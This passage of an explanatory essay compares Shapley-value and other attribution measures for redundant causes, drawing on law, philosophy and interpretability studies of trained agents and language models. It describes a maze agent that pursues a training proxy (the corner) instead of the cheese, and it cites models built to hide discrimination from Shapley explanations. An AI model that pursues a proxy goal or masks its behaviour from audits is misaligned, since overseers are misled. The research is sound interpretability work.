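This calculation used only the inputs that occur in training. All six policies act alike on those inputs, so each cue gets ¼ in every policy, even in the coin-only policy, which ignores the wall, and the wall-only policy, which ignores the coin. The conditional interaction is −½ for all six. That value correctly reflects that the two cues carry the same information in the training data, but it is not evidence that a policy has two routes.

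The other option is the interventional (or marginal) value function, which holds the known features fixed and draws the missing ones from their usual distribution, ignoring any correlation with the known features. For the coin-only policy, v({C}) is still 1, but v({W}) is only ½, because the coin is now drawn independently of the wall. The coin gets ½ and the wall gets 0.

| Policy | Conditional shares (coin, wall) | Interventional shares (coin, wall) | Interventional interaction |
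|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-only | ¼, ¼ | ½, 0 | 0 |
| Wall-only | ¼, ¼ | 0, ½ | 0 |
| Either-cue and backup | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | −½ |
| Both-cues | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | +½ |
| Summing | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | 0 |

The shares add up to ½ because they now divide the difference between moving for certain and moving half the time. Some methods also draw the missing features independently of one another. With no known features, the either-cue policy then moves ¾ of the time on average, so each cue's share is ⅛, while the both-cues policy moves ¼ of the time, so each share is ⅜.

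Interventional values can distinguish more of the policies because they use the two inputs that never occur in training, a coin without a wall and a wall without a coin. The main dispute is whether a method should use such inputs.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right value function depends on the purpose in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model was not given body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, but conditional values did, because it was correlated with features the model used.

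Rozenfeld's formula for two features shows how conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the model uses only the second, with weight β₂. The first feature's conditional Shapley value is then ½ρβ₂x₁. If the features are perfectly correlated, the unused feature gets half the credit.

Two of Chen and colleagues' experiments illustrate when each approach is useful. In one, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed applicants' features to the average, starting with the features that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by interventional values. These values are therefore useful to an applicant who needs to know which changes would lead the same model to a different decision.

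In the other experiment, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model with an absolute-value penalty, which tends to select a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values also credited genes the model did not use. A biologist deciding which genes to test next might therefore prefer conditional values. When they instead trained with the elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features, interventional values became more useful for this task.

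By this reasoning, anyone asking which cue a trained policy uses should want interventional values, because the question is about the policy, not its training data. Other researchers have argued for interventional values more generally. Rozenfeld reports that Janzing and colleagues distinguished real-world features from the inputs a model receives. A coin and a wall may be correlated in the world, but we can edit the coin's pixels without changing the wall's. On this view, computing an interventional value means intervening on the model's inputs.

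Rozenfeld's further argument against conditional values is that, with two features, they average the values from two causal models, one where the first feature influences the second and one where the second influences the first. For our coin-only policy, the coin gets ½ and the wall 0 if placing a coin makes a wall appear, and the reverse if placing a wall makes a coin appear. Averaging gives each ¼, although neither model is true of the game. This is a good reason not to interpret conditional values as causal effects, but it doesn't count against using them to describe how informative a feature is.

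Aas and colleagues, among others, favour the conditional approach, and they developed ways to estimate it for dependent features. Its main attraction is that it doesn't evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld accepts that using such inputs is a weakness of the interventional approach, and gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that a model has learned little about these inputs, so its output on them may be irrelevant to realistic ones. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the discrimination didn't show up in the Shapley values.

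This objection is weaker for redundant cues than for impossible combinations. A coin without a wall is unfamiliar to the policy but possible, and a moved coin is the situation the CoinRun researchers cared about. The six policies differ only on unfamiliar inputs like these. But training didn't determine how the policy acts on them, so an interventional value describes one trained network and may not hold for another trained the same way.

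Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the value functions a "catch-22", because conditional values have a further problem. Adding an exact copy of a feature to the list of players changes the shares, even though the model's behaviour on realistic data stays the same. The combined share of the two copies is not generally equal to the original feature's share.

We can produce a similar effect in the toy policies by counting the wall as two cues, its colour and its height, either of which is enough to activate the wall detector. With an empty scene as the baseline, the coin's share falls from ½ to ⅓ in the either-cue policy and rises from ½ to ⅔ in the both-cues policy. Shapley values don't determine whether the wall is one cue or two, so we have to decide this before calculating them. A longer list of cues can describe the same information twice, as with copies of a detector inside the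 network.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise that intervenes on the known features but averages only over inputs inside a region the researcher considers realistic. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z], where "do" marks an intervention and Z is the region. The method is meant to give credit for causal effects while ignoring the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

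This compromise doesn't help if Z contains only the inputs that occurred in training. Setting C = 1 then leaves only the input with W = 1, so each cue again gets ¼ under all six policies. If Z also includes the inputs where the cues differ, the compromise gives the ordinary interventional values. It is more useful when features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, because realistic data then contain some cases where they differ.

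The dispute is still open in 2026. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026; its literature search mostly ends in 2024), notes that the two value functions agree in general only if the features are independent. It concludes that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, which researchers should report with their results. The survey also cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

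According to Sarpong and Commey, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no feature-attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Our toy policies show a simple version of the difficulty. Efficiency and symmetry force the either-cue and both-cues policies to have the same shares, so we can't use the shares to predict whether removing a cue will stop the movement. Reporting the interaction would solve this particular problem, but more cues mean many more interactions to report. Ten cues have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

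### Sharing the cost of an overdetermined harm

Courts have a practical reason to divide responsibility even when no single contributor was necessary. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two carelessly lit fires that merge and burn down a building, where either fire alone would have been enough. Under the but-for test, neither of the people who lit the fires is liable, so the owner has no one to claim from.

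They treat the wrongdoers as players and define v(S) as the damage that would have occurred if only the members of S had acted wrongfully. The but-for test measures only how much each person adds to the full group, which can be zero for everyone. Shapley values also include what each person adds to smaller groups.

In one of their cases, three people lean on a parked car, and any two push hard enough to send it off a mountain. The rule is the same as for the policy that needs two of three cues, and each person pays a third of the damage. In another, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a pond, where more than 75 units will kill the fish. The fish die only if the first firm and at least one of the others pollute. Under the but-for test the first firm would pay for everything, but with Shapley values it pays ⅔ and each of the others pays ⅙.

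They also describe a bridge that collapses under weights left by three people. When a train crosses, the first person's weight is enough to cause the collapse, and so are the other two weights together. Ferey and Dehez don't give shares for this case, but the formula again gives ⅔ to the first person and ⅙ to each of the others. The first person therefore gets the same share as the first firm, even though the person's act was sufficient but unnecessary and the firm's pollution was necessary but insufficient.

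The either-cue and both-cues policies got equal shares for the same reason. Shapley values don't change if we swap "enough" and "needed" throughout a rule, because reversing each order of arrival turns one calculation into the other. The difference between "enough" and "needed" may not matter in court, where the aim is to divide a fixed sum, but it matters a lot for a policy because it determines what happens when a cue disappears.

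Ferey and Dehez defend the axioms on legal grounds. Efficiency ensures that the victim receives full compensation and no more. Additivity ensures that each wrongdoer pays the same for separate harms whether a court considers them together or one at a time. Suppose that A and B each do enough to destroy one fish farm, and B and C each do enough to destroy another. A should pay half the cost of the first farm, C half the cost of the second, and B half of each, whether there is one trial or two.

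These are good reasons for choosing a rule for dividing money. They don't transfer easily to policies, because nothing has to be divided when an agent moves right. If each cue is sufficient on its own, we can say so without requiring their contributions to add up to 1.

### Other measures give other answers

Suppose a policy moves right if it sees a coin (C), or if it sees both a wall (W) and a tree (T). This rule has the same form as the one in the bridge case. When all three are present, the Shapley values are ⅔ for the coin and ⅙ each for the wall and the tree.

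The normalised Banzhaf index, from the study of voting power, counts the sufficient sets in which each cue is critical, meaning that the set would not be sufficient without it. The coin is critical in three sets: the coin alone, the coin with the wall, and the coin with the tree. The wall and the tree are each critical only in the set containing just those two. Dividing each count by the total of five gives ⅗ for the coin and ⅕ each for the wall and the tree. The coin's share differs from its Shapley value because the Banzhaf index gives equal weight to sets, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to orders of arrival.

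Some versions of the NESS test count only minimal sufficient sets, in which every member is necessary. Here those are the coin alone and the wall with the tree. Each cue belongs to one set, so each gets ⅓. This method can produce odd rankings. If a policy moves when it sees a coin or any three of four other cues, the coin belongs to one minimal set and each of the others belongs to three. The coin then gets 1/13 and each of the others gets 3/13, although only the coin is sufficient by itself. The Banzhaf index gives the coin 11/23 and each of the others 3/23, which seems more sensible.

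Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility scores each factor without dividing a total among them. Halpern (2018) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that a factor that isn't a cause has a degree of 0, while a cause has a degree of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on it. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five votes would have to change before the outcome depended on any single remaining vote, so each voter's degree is ⅙. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1.

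In the coin, wall and tree example, a single change is enough to make any one of the cues necessary. Removing the tree makes the coin necessary, and removing the coin makes both the wall and the tree necessary. Each cue therefore has a degree of ½. The table compares this rule with its counterpart from the pond, "C, and either W or T", again with all three cues present.

| Measure (coin, wall, tree) | C, or both W and T | C, and either W or T |
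|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | ⅗, ⅕, ⅕ | ⅗, ⅕, ⅕ |
| Share of minimal sufficient sets | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½, ¼, ¼ |
| Degree of responsibility | ½, ½, ½ | 1, ½, ½ |

Degrees of responsibility also distinguish some of the original policies. Each cue has a degree of ½ in the either-cue policy and 1 in the both-cues policy. In the backup policy, freezing the wall detector makes the movement depend on the coin with no other change, so the coin has a degree of 1 and the wall 0. If we reject that test as too abnormal, we have to remove the wall to make the coin necessary, and the coin's degree falls to ½.

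Halpern calls the definition naive and gives an example where it seems too coarse. One voter controls a block of eight votes and another a block of three, and both support the winner. If the first voter can split the block, the second has a degree of ½, even if the blocks have 1,000 votes and one vote instead. If the first voter can't split the block, the second has a degree of 0. The same problem arose for the weak coin signal, which became part of a cause only if an experimenter could dim the wall instead of hiding it. Halpern considers several alternatives, such as counting how many different changes would make a factor necessary. This would give the second voter ⅜ in the example with eight and three votes.

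### Whether causation comes in degrees

These measures give different answers even for simple rules, which raises the question of whether there is any quantity for them to measure. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that there is, citing ordinary questions such as which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, disagrees in a discussion of war, where some theorists hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to the fighting. Sartorio thinks causation only appears to come in degrees, and that we can mostly explain the appearance away. Joshua Goh, in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, replies that Sartorio's explanation fails.

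Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, offer a different argument against degrees of causation. They agree that we can reasonably hold one person more responsible than another, but they think some other quantity always explains why, and that once we know it, calling one person "more of a cause" adds nothing. If two people pollute a lake, one may have caused more pollution. If two people cause a death, the death can't be divided between them, but one may have been more negligent, or closer to being necessary for the outcome.

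Baron and colleagues also argue that the various quantities can't be combined into one ranking. For example, one author of a paper might supply the main idea, another most of the hours and another most of the words. They apply Arrow's theorem, a result about combining voters' preferences, to rankings of causes. Suppose a method for combining rankings has to work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous agreement, and compare two causes without regard to how a third ranks. The theorem implies that the only such methods that always give a complete ranking follow one of the original rankings and ignore the rest. This argument depends on having only rankings to combine. Quantities in a common unit could be added up, but it is hard to see what unit could measure both how necessary a cause was and how many hours someone worked.

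Their objection concerns particular events. They find it plausible that causes in general can be stronger or weaker. For example, smoking might be a stronger cause of heart disease in some population than obesity is. We can therefore measure how much a coin raises the probability of moving right across a specified set of levels without taking a side in this debate. But they deny that there is a further fact about how much the coin caused one particular movement. For the either-cue policy, following their advice would mean reporting that each cue was sufficient and neither was necessary, instead of assigning each a share of the credit.

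Psychological evidence doesn't settle the question. People readily give intermediate answers when experimenters ask how much one thing caused another, but Baron and colleagues cite evidence that these answers partly reflect uncertainty. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) explains people's judgements of responsibility for joint outcomes by whether someone made a difference and how important that person seemed beforehand. In the *Plural Causes* experiment, people's answers about several causes taken together did not follow from the strengths they gave to the causes separately. Even if ordinary judgements are graded, a single share for each cue may leave out part of what people mean.

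### What half a cause could mean

A Shapley value of ½ for the coin in the either-cue policy means that if we add the cues in a random order, there is a 50% chance that adding the coin starts the movement. It doesn't mean that the coin produced half of the movement, since the policy either moves or stays put, or that removing the coin would make movement half as likely, since the other cue would still make the policy move every time.

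The ½ also isn't a 50% chance that the coin, and not the wall, was the real cause. That interpretation would suit someone who doesn't know which policy is running. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be the backup policy or its mirror image, where the wall detector switches off the coin detector. If the causal model includes the detectors, the coin's degree of responsibility is 1 in the backup policy and 0 in the mirror image, so its expected degree is ½. Halpern calls this expected value the degree of blame. A recording from the detectors would change it to 1 or 0. In the either-cue policy, a recording would show both detectors active, and the coin's degree of responsibility would still be ½.

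The ½ is closest to literal in the version of the summing policy that picks one cue at random, because the coin is the sole cause of about half of that policy's movements when both cues are in view. The coin's Shapley value is ½, as in the either-cue policy, but here removing the coin would stop half of those movements.

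## What has been found inside trained agents?

The toy policies have labelled detectors, so we could silence or freeze them. In a trained agent, researchers first have to find the parts that respond to each cue. The closest real counterpart to our coin-and-wall example is an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this agent, which Koch and colleagues had trained. It is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that sees an image of a maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. During training, the agent was rewarded for reaching the cheese, which lay somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese (the target) and going to the corner (the proxy) were therefore nearly the same behaviour.

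### Cheese or corner

When the cheese could be anywhere, the same network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead. In a few mazes it reached neither. The mazes have no loops, so each place has a single shortest path to it. Mini and colleagues call the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge the decision square. An agent that takes the corner path from there won't run into the cheese by accident, the way the CoinRun agents often ran into the coin.

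The analysis used 5,239 of the 10,000 mazes the agent was run in, keeping those that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training block. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right equally often. A logistic regression was right 82.4% of the time, which removes a little over a third of the errors. It used three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight line from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew.

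The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either the number of steps or the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese reduced it by less than one point. The straight-line distance had some predictive value even when the number of steps was known, although it doesn't affect how long the walk takes, so the agent apparently responds to how close the cheese looks.

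Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Their statistics would fit just as well with a single score to which the cheese and the corner both contribute, as in the summing policy. The statistics do show that the cheese has some influence of its own. That influence seems to depend on the cheese's position varying during training, since agents trained with the cheese confined to a 1×1 or 2×2 block did not pursue it outside the top-right area.

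### Eleven maps of the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers looked at these maps for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

They tested whether the network uses these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze, which they call resampling. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should redirect the agent when the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze and change nothing when it is in the same place. In 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched.

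The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information. The 40% is a poor measure of how much the network relies on them, because an action can stay the same for several reasons. The new position may call for the same turn, the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway, or other parts of the network may still be responding to the real cheese. Averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by only 1.26% with cheese positions chosen at random and 0.88% with matching ones. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Most squares are probably in corridors where the best move is the same whatever the goal.

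The researchers also steered the agent by removing the cheese from the maze and raising a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, at the point on its map that corresponded to a chosen square. The agent often went to that part of the maze. They scored the steering by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path to the square. The average score in 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they raised one activation in each of the 11 channels.

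These scores are probabilities per move, so the chance of reaching the target is much lower. If each of ten moves has a probability of 0.647, the chance of making all ten is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. At 0.695 it is about 2.6%. The modest gain from editing ten more channels is consistent with the channels largely repeating the same information, but the edit to each channel was also weaker when all 11 were changed, which may also have limited the gain.

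Real cheese on the chosen square directed the agent more strongly than either edit. If the 11 channels were the only route from the cheese to the action, writing a position into them should probably have worked as well as real cheese. Mini and colleagues therefore infer that the network has other cheese pathways that they did not find. This is plausible, but raising one activation only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces in a channel, which may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would copy in the full activity of all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the chosen square.

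### Copies of one cue or routes from two

Mini and colleagues call the agent's goal representation redundant because many channels encode the position of the cheese, much like the policy with ten copies of a wall detector. This redundancy doesn't show that the agent has a cheese route and a corner route that can substitute for each other.

Some of their other experiments address that question more directly. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, and it usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version where the agent could get further into the top right. Adding it made the agent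 more likely to head for the corner, and combining the two changes produced both effects. The cheese and the corner therefore have at least partly separable influences, and each can direct the agent when the other doesn't.

To show that the cheese and corner signals are interchangeable, we would have to test the agent with the cheese in the corner, as it was in training. We would remove the cheese signal, the corner signal, and then both, and find that the agent stops going to the corner only when both are gone. The agent heads for the top right even when there is no cheese, so removing the cheese signal alone would probably change little. But nobody has a reliable way to remove the corner signal. Subtracting the corner vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner. Either the vector misses whatever drives the agent there, or other parts of the network compensate, and a single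 removal can't tell us which. We also can't take the corner itself out of the maze, as we can with a coin.

### Newer agents

Recent studies of other agents have also found several components that carry the same kind of information about a goal or plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of a plan. A "right" channel is active at the squares from which a box or the agent will move right. For boxes alone, each direction has three to six channels.

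The researchers wiped channels at every step to stop them from carrying information to the next. Wiping all 59 plan channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the 59 plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. Losing 63% of the plan channels therefore did 72% of the damage of losing them all, which suggests that most of them are not spare copies. Channels for the same direction can also have different functions. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later move until the earlier one is over, and then a short-term channel stores it.

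In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, act as an agent steering a figure through grids written as text. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the figure or the goal and in the best moves, then patched activations from one grid into the other. Patching one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but patching all layers together did when the patch covered the description of the grid or the last token position before the answer. They suggest that the information is spread across layers. However, they tested only three layers individually, and patching every layer at once doesn't show how few layers would have been enough.

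Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report the clearest example of redundancy in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a list of operations to program in order, and identified 122 attention heads whose output encodes the next operation. Copying that output into a prompt for another programming language made the model write the same operation in that language. They then controlled which upper-layer heads could read the task, and had another language model judge whether the code did what it should.

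| Heads able to read the task | Operations written successfully |
|---|---|
| All | 92.5% |
| Only the 122 | 80.6% |
| All except the 122 | 85.4% |
| Only a broader set of 250 | 91.3% |
| All except the 250 | 15.8% |

The 122 heads are almost sufficient on their own but hardly necessary, just as the either-cue policy works with or without its coin detector. Blinding 250 randomly chosen other heads had no effect, so the damage in the last row isn't due only to the number of heads blinded. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the remaining goal heads provide redundant pathways when the 122 can't read the task. However, all of these heads read the same description, so these are again multiple routes from one cue.

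The number of heads they had to change also depended on whether the prompt contained a competing task. With no other task, the output of 25 heads was often enough to convey the operation, but redirecting a model that already had its own task took more heads. Making the 250 heads read another prompt's task description switched the model to that prompt's next operation in about 94% of trials, compared with 1 in 512 for random heads. This matters for the maze agent because the researchers measured its steering scores with no real cheese in the maze, so the scores don't show how well the same edits would work against the signal from real cheese.

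### Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis

Each of these experiments tests only a few groups of components, so it may miss redundancy between untested groups. Researchers developed a more systematic approach while studying small networks that control simulated animals. They evolved the networks instead of training them by gradient descent, and analysed them by lesioning (damaging or removing) their parts.

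*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) gave each neuron a contribution value, chosen so that the values together best predicted performance after several simultaneous lesions. They predicted it significantly better than single-lesion results did. Two of the same researchers, Isaac Meilijson and Eytan Ruppin, worked with Alon Keinan and others on multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, introduced in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004). The original method required measuring or estimating the network's performance under every combination of lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) presented versions without this requirement and applied them to food-gathering agents with up to 100 neural elements.

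A sampling version works as follows:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. For each component, silence it and everything after it in the order, and measure the network's performance.
3. Restore that component alone and measure again. The change is its contribution in this order.
4. Repeat with many random orders and average each component's contributions.

The average estimates the component's Shapley value. A single lesion measures only what the component contributes when it comes last.

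### A neuron that seemed to do nothing

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) applied this method to an evolved network with 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays Space Invaders. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed version of two frames of the game, and each of the six output neurons stands for an action. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

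Silencing neurons one at a time had the largest effect for two of the inputs and almost none for most other neurons, including output neuron 0. Yet neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of all, calculated across 1,000 random orderings of the neurons. It must therefore have been useful mainly when other neurons were missing.

When connections were cut one at a time, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, even though removing the whole neuron, including this connection, did almost no harm.

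Fakhar and Hilgetag explained the puzzle from the neurons' activity. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". An input neuron labelled −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the inhibition, neuron 0 overrides the other outputs too often, so the agent stands still and gets shot. Removing the whole neuron also removes the effect of the excitation, so the agent can take other actions. Cutting both the self-connection and the input from −4 also restored performance. Neuroscientists call this reversal of one lesion's damage by a second lesion the Sprague effect, which was first described in cats.

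We can reproduce the main result with two components. Let performance be 1 if the agent keeps acting and 0 if it freezes.

| Self-connection | Input from −4 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Cut | 1 |
| Cut | Intact | 0 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

Restoring the self-connection first adds nothing, but restoring it after the input adds 1, so its Shapley value is ½. Restoring the input first subtracts 1, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is −½. Their interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1. In the real network, the self-connection also had a large positive Shapley value and the input a large negative one, and their interaction was the most strongly positive of any pair. Cutting the input alone made no notable difference, so the single lesions did not reveal its harmful effect.

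Removing neuron 0 therefore had little effect because it took away both a harmful influence and the self-connection that controlled it, not because the network had a backup. The self-connection was needed only to counteract that input.

This explanation fits the connections better than it fits the neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute neuron 0's top ranking to its self-connection, but lesioning a neuron always cuts its self-connection and its inputs together, so the runaway activity that makes the self-connection valuable can't occur in the neuron analysis. Neuron 0 must be useful when some combination of other neurons is missing, but Fakhar and Hilgetag don't identify that combination.

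They also checked how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons' activity. Larger disturbances were associated with larger performance losses, but not with higher Shapley values. Someone who used this as a second test would have become more confident in the single-lesion ranking.

The method now works on much larger systems. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied it to a language model with 56 billion parameters in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), treating the model's 256 expert subnetworks as the components. They also trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognize digits. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on absolute or squared weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without one. The squared-weight penalty therefore concentrated the work in fewer neurons. This is the opposite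 of its effect on two identical cues in a single layer, but it fits the earlier calculation for routes with two successive weights.

### Crediting an idle backup

When both cues are in view, we can apply the lesion method to the backup policy's detectors. Either detector can start the movement while the other is silenced, so whichever we restore first gets all the credit. Each therefore has a Shapley value of ½, as in the either-cue policy, even though the wall detector was inactive when the intact policy moved.

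Equal Shapley values are wrong as an account of what caused that movement. Under most of the theories of causation, only the coin caused it, so half the credit has gone to a detector that did nothing. But the lesion method measures what each part can contribute across many damaged versions of the network. Equal values are correct for an engineer who wants to delete one detector and needs to know that either is enough. Fakhar and Hilgetag caution that a Shapley value doesn't reveal a mechanism or show what an element computes.

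Cutting connections can distinguish the backup policy from the either-cue policy, which silencing detectors can't do. The backup policy has three relevant connections: one from each detector to the movement, and one through which the coin detector suppresses the wall detector. The coin's connection to the movement starts the movement in five of the six possible orders of restoration, so its value is 5/6. The wall's connection starts it in two, so its value is 1/3. The suppressing connection has a value of −1/6, because in one order it stops the wall from producing the movement before the coin's connection is restored. The either-cue policy has no suppressing connection, and its two connections have a value of ½ each.

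The wall still gets a third of the credit for a movement it did not produce. To remove that credit, we have to change how we restore a component. We can set a detector to the activity we recorded when both cues were in view, instead of letting it work freely. The backup policy's wall detector had an activity of 0 in that case, so restoring it never starts the movement.

| What we restore | Backup (coin, wall) | Either-cue (coin, wall) |
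|---|---|---|
| A working detector | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| A working connection to the movement | 5/6, 1/3 | ½, ½ |
| A detector's recorded activity | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

The maze experiments differ in the same way. Raising an activation in channel 55 in a maze without cheese shows what the channel can make the agent do. Replacing the activity of the 11 channels while the agent is choosing between the cheese and the corner tests whether its choice depends on that activity.

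## Do language models hold backup pathways?

In the backup policy, the wall detector stays off until the coin detector stops working. Some parts of language models seem to behave similarly, because their output grows when researchers remove other parts. Researchers disagree about whether these parts are really backups.

### Name movers and their backups

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced how it does this. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), earlier heads carry information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence, where three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and help write it to the output.

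The usual measure of success is the margin, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". In Gong and colleagues' experiments the margin averaged 2.57, and removing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. Wang and colleagues had identified eight other heads, the backup name movers, that compensate for the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

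Each head adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates its scores. Researchers can therefore work out how much each group of heads contributes directly to the margin.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Rest of the model | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

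The known backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17, so about half of the compensation came from the other heads. As a group, these other heads had been making the right answer less likely.

### Partial and noisy repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer then added more to the score of the most likely word. Some late feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, normally lowered that score but lowered it less after the replacement. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

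Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup behaviour, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would reward robustness as dropout does.

They also give two simple equations that show why compensation need not involve a backup. Suppose a component normally contributes u, and the output is this contribution plus a later response. If the response always cancels the contribution, the output is 0 with or without the component. If the response is normally 0 but becomes u when the component is missing, the output is u in both cases. Only the second model has a backup source of u.

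Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that the model doesn't lose when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose after the removal.

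Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms, and the simpler one is a side effect of normalization. Before calculating its scores, the model divides the running total by a number proportional to the total's size. A head whose output points in the same direction as the rest of the total makes the total larger, so removing the head makes the divisor smaller and amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the right word scores 20 points, the head contributes 0.5 points, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to raise the remaining contributions by 2%. The new score is 19.5 × 1.02 = 19.89, so the score falls by 0.11 instead of 0.5. They estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they consider this figure rough.

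The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved changed with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases.

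Neither mechanism gives the model another way to find the answer. The backup name movers may be different. Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, and the heads began copying names in the Mary and John task when they received the input that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that the running total is a draft answer, and each layer corrects what is still wrong with it. The first head able to copy the name does so and sends a signal that stops later heads with the same ability from acting. If so, the name movers preempt the backups, but Rushing and Nanda call this idea speculative and list evidence against it.

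### Conditional co-ablation

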